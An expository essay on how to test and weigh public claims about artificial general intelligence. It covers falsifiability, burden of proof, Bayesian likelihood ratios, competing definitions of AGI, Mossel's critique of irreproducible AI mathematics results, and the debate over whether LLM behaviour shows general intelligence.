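# Judging public claims about machine intelligence: testability, burden of proof and claims that cannot be tested yet

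## The kinds of claim in dispute and the terms for judging them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose cognitive abilities are about as broad and deep as a human's. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, traces the phrase to Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland who used it in a 1997 conference paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s. Several of the largest AI companies now say AGI is their goal. People have long argued about it in public. Some announce that AGI has arrived or is near, others answer that machines of the present kind will never reach it, and each side accuses the other of holding a view that no evidence could disprove. Whether the accusation is fair depends on the kind of claim, because an observation that disproves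 one kind can be compatible with another.

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." This was an achievement claim, meaning a claim that an existing system has some ability. Later in the conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 OpenClaw agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks) building Nvidia at "zero percent". This was a limit claim, meaning a claim that a kind of system, or any machine at all, cannot do something. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had written in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This was a programme claim, meaning a claim that a line of work will lead to an ability it has not yet produced.

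Forecast claims concern future abilities or events, with or without a date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys that give a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10 percent chance by 2027.

### What could confirm or refute each kind

A claim is refutable, or falsifiable, if some possible observation would count against it decisively enough for people to reject it. Simplified versions of the four kinds of claim differ considerably in how refutable they are.

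| Claim | Logical form | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement: "System S is an AGI" | A named thing has a property | S meets the definition of AGI | S falls short of the definition |
| Forecast, undated: "AGI will exist some day" | There is at least one AGI, at some future time | One AGI | Nothing, however long the wait |
| Forecast, dated: "AGI by 31 December 2029" | There is at least one AGI before a deadline | An AGI in time | The deadline passes without one |
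| Limit, for one kind of system: "No language model can do X" | Every language model lacks an ability | No number of failures | One language model that does X |
| Limit, for all machines: "AGI is impossible" | Every possible machine lacks an ability | No observation | One AGI |
| Programme: "This research will lead to AGI" | Some continuation of the work yields AGI | An AGI that came out of the work | Nothing, until someone fixes a method and a deadline |

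The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) built his account of science on the logic behind these differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that experience can never verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counter-instance falsifies it. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) gives the stock example that no number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but one white raven proves that they are not. Statements that something exists work the other way round. Seeing one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to see one in a particular place, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes, does not show that there are none elsewhere.

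Building an AGI would settle the dispute between someone who expects AGI "some day" and someone who thinks it impossible. If nobody builds one, the dispute never ends, because the optimist can always ask for more time and the sceptic can never show that enough time has passed. The familiar complaint that a view is unfalsifiable therefore applies to the optimist who gives no date, but not to the sceptic, whose claim can be refuted but cannot be established by observation alone.

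Natural laws have the same form, so this difficulty does not discredit a limit claim. Popper, for example, restated the conservation of energy as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. People trust that law because it belongs to a body of theory that has survived many attempts to refute it. A limit claim about language models could earn similar trust from a theory that explained why every such model must fail at X and got other, riskier predictions right. A list of past failures gives much weaker support than such a theory would.

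Limit claims also need a definite class of systems and a definite X. Huang's claim was about a particular sort of agent, so a better agent built later would not strictly refute it. Many disputes over whether a sceptic has been proved wrong depend on whether the sceptic meant today's systems or all later ones too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has been less specific. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes him as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". Experimenters can test the comparison with people now. The word "fundamental" suggests a limit, but without a stated task or class of models, nobody would know what would count as a counterexample.

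Claims that something exists can also become testable if they come with enough theory for people to know where to look. Chemists searched for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties, and then they found it and named it hafnium. No number of failed searches would have refuted the bare claim that element 72 exists, but Bohr's predictions could have been shown to be wrong. Programme claims can become testable in the same way. Altman's sentence gives neither a method nor a date, so building an AGI would confirm it, while a disappointing year would hardly count against it. If he had listed what OpenAI's systems should be able to do at each stage, outsiders could have checked the list.

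Even a date does not always make a single prediction testable. "AGI by 31 December 2029" is wrong if there is no AGI by then, but a forecast of a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2027 is compatible with either outcome. Judging a forecaster who gives probabilities requires a record of many forecasts.

### When a failed test leaves the claim standing

In practice, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, scientists rarely test a theory by itself. To get a prediction, they add auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the absence of human error. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we adjust enough other statements.

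Astronomers in the nineteenth century found that Uranus did not move as Newton's laws seemed to require. They doubted their assumption that they knew all the planets rather than Newton's laws. They worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and in 1846 found Neptune there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought this way of rescuing the theory entirely proper because it produced a new prediction that could have failed. He objected to ad hoc rescues, which explain a failure away and predict nothing further.

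Tests of AI systems depend on many auxiliary assumptions. Suppose someone claims that a certain model is an AGI and the model gets a reasoning puzzle wrong. The failure counts against the claim only if the answer key is right, the wording is clear, the software delivered the whole puzzle to the model, and a person of ordinary ability would have solved it. Interpreting a pass also requires assumptions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, objects that exams such as the SAT cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. When a model appears to do something a sceptic said no language model could do, the sceptic will often similarly object that the model had already seen the answers.

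Such excuses can be tested separately, as the existence of Neptune was. If the model had memorised the answers, its score should drop on freshly written questions of equal difficulty. A sceptic who accepts that prediction can legitimately raise the objection, but if the score doesn't drop, that excuse fails. The same standard applies to a developer who blames the answer key, since other people can check the key.

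Someone still has to decide when to stop checking. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to falsify a theory, and he required a reproducible effect. Buchholz and Raidl complain that he did not specify what makes an effect reproducible. Popper compared the decision to stop checking to that of a jury, which accepts a statement of fact under agreed rules and whose verdict a later court may overturn.

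### Burden, standard and weight of evidence

Two more terms come from law. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim, and whoever fails to meet it loses the point. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be to meet the burden. People can agree on who has the burden and still disagree about how much evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant has it but usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than false.

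In 2026, *Nature* published a disagreement about how much evidence a claim of artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They surveyed what large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) can do, and argued that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than these models already provide. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the known mechanism by which these models generate text sufficiently explains their behaviour, and that a claim of AGI would need evidence of behaviour which that mechanism cannot fully account for. This standard of proof is extremely high, because whatever a computer does follows from some mechanism, and it is hard to see what a well-understood machine could do to meet the standard.

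Bayes' rule gives a way of saying how much a piece of evidence should move anyone. In its odds form it reads:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Take someone who gives a claim of general intelligence a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a test that a system would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. After a pass:

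**1/4 × 0.9/0.3 = 3/4, or a probability of about 43 percent**

The pass has more than doubled the probability, but the claim still falls short of the civil standard. A failure would have changed the odds by a larger factor. The pass multiplied them by three, whereas a failure would have divided them by seven (a ratio of 0.1 to 0.7), lowering the probability to about 3 percent.

Evidence strictly refutes a claim when it would be impossible if the claim were true. The ratio is then zero, and the claim is ruled out whatever the starting odds. Duhem and Quine argued that real tests seldom achieve this, because a faulty answer key can always make a capable system fail. The rule also helps to locate disagreements. People with very different starting odds may agree on the ratio, in which case the same result moves them in the same direction. Chen and Vannacci disagree about the ratio itself. If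 the known mechanism makes fluent, competent answers just as likely with or without intelligence, the ratio is 1 and another thousand good answers don't change the odds.

### Why the definition has to come first

These standards don't apply to the term "AGI" alone. It is a description, like "tall" or "solvent", and a description is neither true nor false until someone applies it to something. It is therefore a mistake to criticize the concept of AGI as unfalsifiable. The sentence "this system is an AGI" can be true or false, but only once "AGI" is defined in terms of what to look for.

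Definitions that sound precise can still leave a lot open. Aguilera Briones finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. He then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judges it by several kinds of definition. The claim met a definition based on task performance, but not those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills. It could not be judged by an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, from 2024 and 2025 sources, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it. Three widely used definitions show the same problem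 in more detail.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Evidence that a system meets this definition would come from workplaces. A system that needed supervision at every step would not qualify, however good its output, but one with a strange gap in its abilities might qualify if the gap did not matter to employers. The charter does not say whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Kahn relays a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to define AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition could be tested almost entirely from financial accounts, though profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on what a machine can do.

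*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The abilities are divided into ten domains worth 10 percent each, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Only 100 percent counts as AGI, so the equal weights affect how close a system appears to be but not whether it qualifies. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and say they are measuring human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI, so a full score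 would not show that a system could do most jobs.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that Chen and colleagues start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that they set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which does not despite its speed at arithmetic. To qualify, a system needs sufficient breadth and depth. In the University of California's account of the article, Johnson explains breadth as ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within them. A system doesn't have to be perfect or master every task, because no individual human meets either standard. Chen and colleagues conclude that current LLMs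 already qualify by this measure.

Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found the definition "shifty" because it uses human abilities as its standard, yet when critics bring up abilities that involve a body, Chen and colleagues accuse them of bias towards the human. "Almost all" gives Chen and colleagues some room to reply, but the definition does not specify how much, which makes their claim harder to refute than a score out of 100. Their clear cases also depend on the assumption that general intelligence exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", a view that Chen and colleagues acknowledge and set aside. If Gopnik is right, they lose their clear cases, but OpenAI's definition is unaffected because it is about work.

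Whether Huang's two statements conflict depends on what "AGI" means. Fridman had asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang thought AGI in that sense had arrived. "You said a billion," he added, "and you didn't say forever." Under this definition, he could also give AI agents no chance of building Nvidia, a company worth more than $4 trillion that he had run for 33 years, without contradicting himself. The two statements are much harder to reconcile if "AGI" means a machine with the full range of human abilities.

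## The view that a claim must be refutable before it is weighed

Because the meaning of "AGI" shifts so easily, some scientists want a rule that anyone who makes a claim about machine intelligence must first say what observation would make them give it up. Until they did, nobody would need to weigh their evidence.

The best argument for the rule is that a claim has to be refutable for anyone to weigh it. Nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for "this model reasons", because neither the claim nor its denial implies anything definite about how the model will behave. Suppose the model gets a proof right but blunders in arithmetic. An enthusiast can treat the proof as reasoning and the blunder as a slip that reasoners make, while a sceptic can treat the proof as recall and the blunder as what happens when the model has nothing to recall, and both will think the evidence supports them.

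Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, gives a real example of such a split in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. One research team judged GPT-4 to be an early and incomplete AGI, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that current systems are not even as smart as a household cat. Nguyen thinks they are judging different things under one name, since the team looked at the range of GPT-4's performance and LeCun looked at planning and reasoning. The difference would have been obvious if each side had stated in advance what would prove it wrong.

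Claimants also have reasons to choose their terms after seeing the results. OpenAI reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion when it sells shares to the public, and according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), success in research-level mathematics could support the idea that its models are approaching AGI. The rule also applies to sceptics, who have reputations to protect. Anyone who says that language models only retrieve what they have read must name something a model could do that retrieval would not explain.

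### Mossel's four pitfalls

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, applies the rule to reports that LLMs have derived new science or reached human-level general intelligence. He argues that these reports are not rigorous scientific claims, because they do not meet Popper's requirement that scientific statements be refutable. He finds four pitfalls in the research behind them.

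The first concerns novelty. Developers train LLMs on vast collections of text, much of it privately curated, that outsiders cannot search. A result that looks new may be somewhere in that text, perhaps in another language or formulation. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that GPT-5 had instead found ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

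The second pitfall is that companies keep updating their models. Even the team that ran an experiment may be unable to repeat it, because the model it used no longer exists. The third is that researchers seldom publish the full conversation that led to a discovery, so readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the prompts. One transcript may not be enough, since many chat systems carry summaries over from earlier conversations.

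Mossel's last complaint is that researchers tend to report successes and leave out failures, and rarely show what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but without AI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many problems had cost $2,000 and produced nothing. If OpenAI had tried 1,000 problems at the same cost to get these ten results, the price per solution would be closer to $200,000.

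Mossel wants researchers to publish four things:

- the training algorithm
- the training data, with an effective tool for searching it
- the resulting model
- the full transcript of the interaction with it

For claims that AI makes scientists more productive, he also wants a list of the people involved, how much effort each put in and the main resources they used.

Mossel also asks whether LLMs "read" other people's work and then reason for themselves, or memorise it and present it as their own. He thinks the answer matters for social and legal debates about the use of data. Mathematicians were soon arguing about a case of this kind, and in August Howlett reported the objections to OpenAI's ten results in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Plagiarism is a matter of credit as well as evidence, so a reader can share this concern without agreeing that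 claims about LLMs are irrefutable.

### Why "general" needs a list of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more formal case. He argues that "system A is an AGI" has no truth value until the speaker fills in four blanks, and he therefore writes the claim as:

**AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)**

T is the set of tasks. The Greek letter μ (mu) stands for their distribution, meaning how often each kind of task comes up. Π (pi) is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and outside tools. To count as an AGI relative to these, a system must meet nine conditions, including transfer of learning between tasks, robustness to small changes and accurate confidence in its own answers. The condition for breadth is:

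**probability that A scores at least θ on a task drawn from μ ≥ 1 − δ**

Here θ (theta) is the pass mark for a task and δ (delta) is the share of failures that the definition tolerates.

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of exam questions and 20 percent of household planning problems, and the definition tolerates failure on 20 percent of tasks. If 95 percent of the tasks are exam questions, the model solves 86.5 percent overall and passes. If the two kinds are equally common, the same model solves 55 percent and fails. Majumdar proves that generality is relative in the same way, by taking any system that does better on one task than on another and putting all the weight on the first task or all of it on the second. He concludes that strong claims of AGI without these details are "not false but undefined", and that a forecast of when AGI will arrive is a category error unless it specifies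 the tasks and how to score them.

He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, but his proof requires a change larger than δ. The model that solves 86.5 percent of its tasks fails on 13.5 percent, so any change that shifts less than 6.5 percent of the weight keeps its failure rate within the permitted 20 percent.

One objection is that people often judge vague claims sensibly. Nobody has to specify a mix of tasks to know that a pocket calculator isn't generally intelligent, because it wouldn't qualify under any reasonable mix. Majumdar allows for this by letting a speaker name a limited class of mixes instead of a single one. If a system passes under every mix in the class, or fails under every one, the exact choice doesn't matter. The details do matter in disputed cases, which are the subject of most public arguments about AGI.

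### A test suite designed to exclude systems

Šprogar (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, tried to write requirements that a system can plainly fail. In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, he proposes twelve properties that any system with human-level general intelligence must have, and a program, the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB), with one test for each.

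In the tests, a system receives a stream of inputs, each a row of ten zeros and ones with no assigned meaning, and has to predict the next row. It must start without knowledge of its environment, remain sensitive to the order of past inputs, recognise a familiar sequence in which one bit is wrong, and update itself within a fixed time. In the test of generalisation, it learns several sequences in which a pattern moves one place to the right at each step. It is then given a new pattern and must predict that this one will also move right. Most of the tests run 5,000 times with random inputs, and a single failure on any test rules the system out.

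Šprogar then tried to break his own testbed. He assembled a learner from generic parts and adjusted it after each failure until it passed all twelve tests. He says the learner is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. In his view, this exposes a weakness in the tests but does not refute the hypothesis, because the tests only approximate the requirements and cannot detect knowledge that a designer has built in. A pass is therefore informative only if the system's developers did not know the tests, which have been public since April 2025.

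Šprogar says that an unintelligent system meeting all twelve requirements would refute the hypothesis, but it would show only that the requirements are not sufficient for intelligence, which he already accepts. Refuting the claim that they are necessary would require a generally intelligent system that lacks one of them. Humans are the obvious candidates, but Šprogar says that nobody can check the requirements in humans directly, because nobody can inspect and compare the states of a cortex. He concedes that adults do not start uninformed and suggests that this condition holds only when the cortex begins to develop.

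LLMs raise the same difficulty. They break the assumption of an uninformed start because they are already trained. Šprogar would count that against the LLM, but someone convinced that LLMs are intelligent would count it against the requirement. AGITB makes it easy to refute the claim that a system meets the requirements, but the claim that general intelligence needs them is much harder to refute.

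### Making "this model reasons" refutable

A more modest approach is to specify a test for one claim. Nguyen distinguishes exploratory research, in which people experiment and see what they find, from confirmatory research, in which they make a prediction and then check it. The following test would be confirmatory, unlike most impressive demonstrations of AI.

Suppose a company says that its model reasons, and a sceptic says that it only retrieves. They agree that independent mathematicians will write 20 new problems and keep them secret until the test. The company predicts that its model will solve about 60 percent of such problems. The sceptic predicts that retrieval alone would solve about 10 percent, because a few will happen to resemble something in print. They set the pass mark at 8. If the model has probability p of solving each problem, then:

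**P(pass) = the sum, for k = 8 to 20, of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)**

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k problems the model solves. The formula gives these results:

| Chance of solving each problem | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0004 |
| 20% | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.98 |

A model that only retrieves would pass about once in 2,400 tests, and a model that truly solves 60 percent would fail about once in 50. The result could therefore count against either side's claim. Someone who gave the company's claim a 20 percent chance before the test should give it about 99.8 percent after a pass and about 0.5 percent after a failure.

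Such strong conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- **The sceptic's 10 percent is right.** If retrieval can solve 30 percent of the problems, a model that only retrieves passes almost a quarter of the time. The two sides could check the figure by giving the same problems to a good search system.
- **The problems are independent.** If the 20 problems were really four ideas in five versions each, and the model had a 10 percent chance of knowing each idea, it would pass about 5 percent of the time.
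- **The problems are new, the marking is correct and nobody helps the model.** A company that runs the model on its own servers sees the problems as soon as the test begins, so they are fresh only once.
- **There is one attempt, and the company reports it whatever happens.** If it quietly tried 1,000 versions of a model that only retrieves, the chance that at least one would pass is about 34 percent.
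- **The two predictions cover the possibilities.** A model might solve 60 percent of the problems by combining memorised techniques. Some people would call that reasoning and others would not.

The last assumption limits what a pass can establish. A pass would refute the sceptic's claim about retrieval and support the company's claim about problems of this kind, set under these conditions, but it would provide little evidence about planning a household.

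### Refuting a claim about a closed model

The test with 20 problems needs none of the four things that Mossel wants published. The model can remain secret as long as someone can ask it questions and read the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a similar trial in which the company ran an internal model on ten research-level problems set by experts and shared the model's attempted proofs. Specialists could check those proofs for mistakes without access to the model.

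Outsiders can refute even a claim of novelty. A single earlier solution disproves "Nobody has solved this before", and people could see that Weil was wrong about the Erdős problems without access to OpenAI's training data. But without that data, outsiders can't search thoroughly enough to be confident that it contained no earlier solution. Mossel's first pitfall therefore makes novelty hard to confirm, which is a less serious objection than that a claim of novelty can't be refuted.

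The second pitfall is also less serious for broad claims than for narrow ones. Nguyen distinguishes reproducing a result, where another team repeats the method and gets similar figures, from reproducing an inference, where a different set-up leads to the same conclusion. When a company withdraws a model, nobody can reproduce the original result, but the inference that language models can solve new problems of a certain kind may still hold if later models solve fresh ones.

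Mossel replies, with good reason, that fresh problems test a different claim. They show what a model can do from now on, whereas many announcements are about what a model has already done, and only records can show how it did it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, Information Age reports. New problems could not show whether mathematicians who use such models have unknowingly passed on information that helped the AI finish first, which Buckmaster has said remains unclear, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

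What a claimant should have to disclose therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | What outsiders need in order to challenge it |
|---|---|
| The model can solve new problems of this kind | Access to the model, and new problems |
| This proof is correct | The proof |
| Nobody had proved this before | The published literature |
| The model did not use unpublished work by others | The training data and usage records |
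| No person supplied the main idea | The full transcripts |
| The model makes researchers more productive | The failed attempts, and a comparison without AI |

Sometimes a company withholds even the minimum that outsiders need to check its claim. In late October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. It did not release the 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and first wants to be convinced that it is correct. A mathematical proof is as refutable as any claim can be, but outsiders cannot look for mistakes in it until they have the text.

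### What the 722 manuscripts settle

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They fall into 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI said they solved or made substantial progress on open problems. Its claim that they are correct proved refutable. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that the withdrawals followed the discovery of a sign error in a proof, and that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts.

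For about 42 percent of the main results, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A successful check is much stronger evidence than a referee's opinion, but only for the statement written in Lean, and someone still has to confirm that it matches the statement in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the published text. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

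Lean cannot show that a result is new. A copied proof passes the check as easily as an original one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 for originality, and other evidence has to settle that question. The manuscripts include a claimed solution to a problem about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. It would be surprising if mathematicians had overlooked complete published answers to that problem and to hundreds of other open ones. It would be less surprising if the model had taken the main ideas from existing papers and supplied only the last steps. This possibility, which ČT24 relays from the *New York Times*, is much harder to rule out because a borrowed idea may appear in a different notation or a different branch of mathematics.

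OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and that the average result took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. The 372 groups come to about 9 percent of the problems posed, which is only a rough guide to the success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Still, most attempts did not lead to a publication.

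The release still falls well short of Mossel's four requirements. The model is not public, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. The company provided summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI also says that a single AI agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results. If so, the missing transcripts would contain little human input and be easy to publish. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had recommended publishing all the prompts. Without the prompts, outsiders have to trust the company that none contained a decisive hint.

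### Nobody can publish a human's training data

People could not meet Mossel's requirements. No mathematician can list everything she has read and heard, let alone provide a tool for searching it, and she cannot restore her brain to its earlier state so that a colleague can rerun the discovery. Mathematicians still accept that people prove new theorems. They check by searching the literature, asking the author questions and seeing what she does next. Doctoral examiners likewise ask candidates questions they could not have prepared for. If these methods are good enough for people, it seems arbitrary to call a claim about a machine unscientific when it passes the same checks.

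Retrieval is a much more plausible explanation for a machine's result than for a mathematician's. A mathematician who read one paper every day for forty years would get through about 14,600. Developers train LLMs on far more than that, so an LLM is more likely to have seen a forgotten solution in an obscure journal. This justifies a more thorough search before anyone accepts that a machine's result is new. Companies can make that search easier because they have the training data on file, and the reasons they might give for withholding it, such as trade secrets and copyright, have nothing to do with whether a claim is true.

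That answer justifies asking more of machines when retrieval could explain the result. It is much weaker for problems written after the training data was collected, because an LLM cannot have read their solutions.

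## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough evidence of general intelligence

A language model that solves a problem nobody had solved before cannot have retrieved the solution, but people still disagree about what its success shows. Chen and colleagues hold that intelligent behaviour is sufficient evidence of general intelligence if it is extensive and varied enough. Some of their critics think the behaviour so far has not been varied enough, and others think no amount of it would be enough, because we know how engineers built the machine.

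### The case from behaviour

Chen and colleagues want to judge machines as people judge one another, by inferring intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they write that nobody assessing other people tries to "peer inside their heads to verify understanding".

They expect evidence to accumulate rather than come from a single decisive test, and Johnson describes the three levels they sort it into. At the Turing-test level, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the expert level. They don't require breakthroughs,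 because very few humans make any.

They say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of working or abilities beyond the human range. On this basis, they reject the objection that models make things up, since people have false memories and are still intelligent. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence was not in doubt. Will Conner objected at Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body and acted through it with technological help, so he is a poor stand-in for a system without one.

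The claim is about current LLMs as a group, which is easier to defend than a claim about any one of them. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, asks what "it" refers to when people call it intelligent. It could be GPT-5, the whole series of GPT models, or a single conversation. The choice affects which evidence is relevant. Another contributor cites a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that was by an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. If one system earns the medal and a different one gives sound practical advice, that doesn't show that either has both abilities.

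### Parrots, world models and agency

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. One is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and must therefore fail at truly new problems. That last claim is a prediction, and the olympiad results count against it because the organisers set new problems every year.

Several contributors at Leiter Reports restate the objection in statistical terms. They accept that an LLM can interpolate between examples it has seen, for instance by producing a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, but they doubt that it can extrapolate beyond them. One contributor replies that the distinction does not hold in practice. An LLM represents text as points in a space with so many dimensions that almost every new input lies outside the region enclosed by the training examples. By that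 measure LLMs extrapolate all the time, so sceptics can no longer say that they never do, and extrapolation cannot be treated as a sign of intelligence.

Success on new problems doesn't show what a model is doing instead of parroting. Leon Bergen, one of the article's four authors, told Johnson that people have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

A second group of critics says that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are outside the text. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system that can predict what happens to the water when someone turns a glass upside down has, to that extent, a model of glasses and water. Ali Hasan, at Daily Nous, points out that they take a side in an old dispute without arguing for it. The philosopher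 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for arranging the characters. Searle concluded that producing the right answers is not the same as understanding them. Anyone who agrees with him will think that a definition based on answers leaves out understanding.

A drawing test offers some evidence that doesn't depend on Searle. The statistician Gary Smith asked several models to draw a possum and label five parts of its body. According to a contributor at Leiter Reports, they drew the animal well but attached the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another contributor, who works on computer vision, blames the way developers added image components to models already trained on text, and expects a fix within three years. The test depends on the auxiliary assumption that the drawing component can express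 what the rest of the model represents. A tester could check this by asking the same model, in words, where a possum's ears are.

The third objection is that LLMs lack agency. Chen and colleagues agree that present models do not form their own goals or act unprompted, but argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers questions accurately and otherwise does nothing.

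Conner thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. One reason, given by a contributor at Leiter Reports, is that general competence includes competence in situations where nobody has said what the task is. An oracle leaves the choice of task to the user, so the user supplies that part of the intelligence. Another contributor replies that recent models set themselves subgoals, keep track of them and change strategy at a dead end, and that companies have commercial reasons to stop the models from going further. But a subgoal serves a goal that someone else has set. An employee who follows orders all day also works towards other people's goals, but she could choose her own if the orders stopped.

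Further tests of oracles won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to define general intelligence. If the definition includes forming goals, Chen and colleagues' own description of present models refutes their claim, but if it doesn't, the objection fails.

### Similar answers from different processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of general intelligence. The term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. A high score on a fixed set of tests doesn't show this ability, because developers can train a model on those tests or on material that closely resembles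 them.

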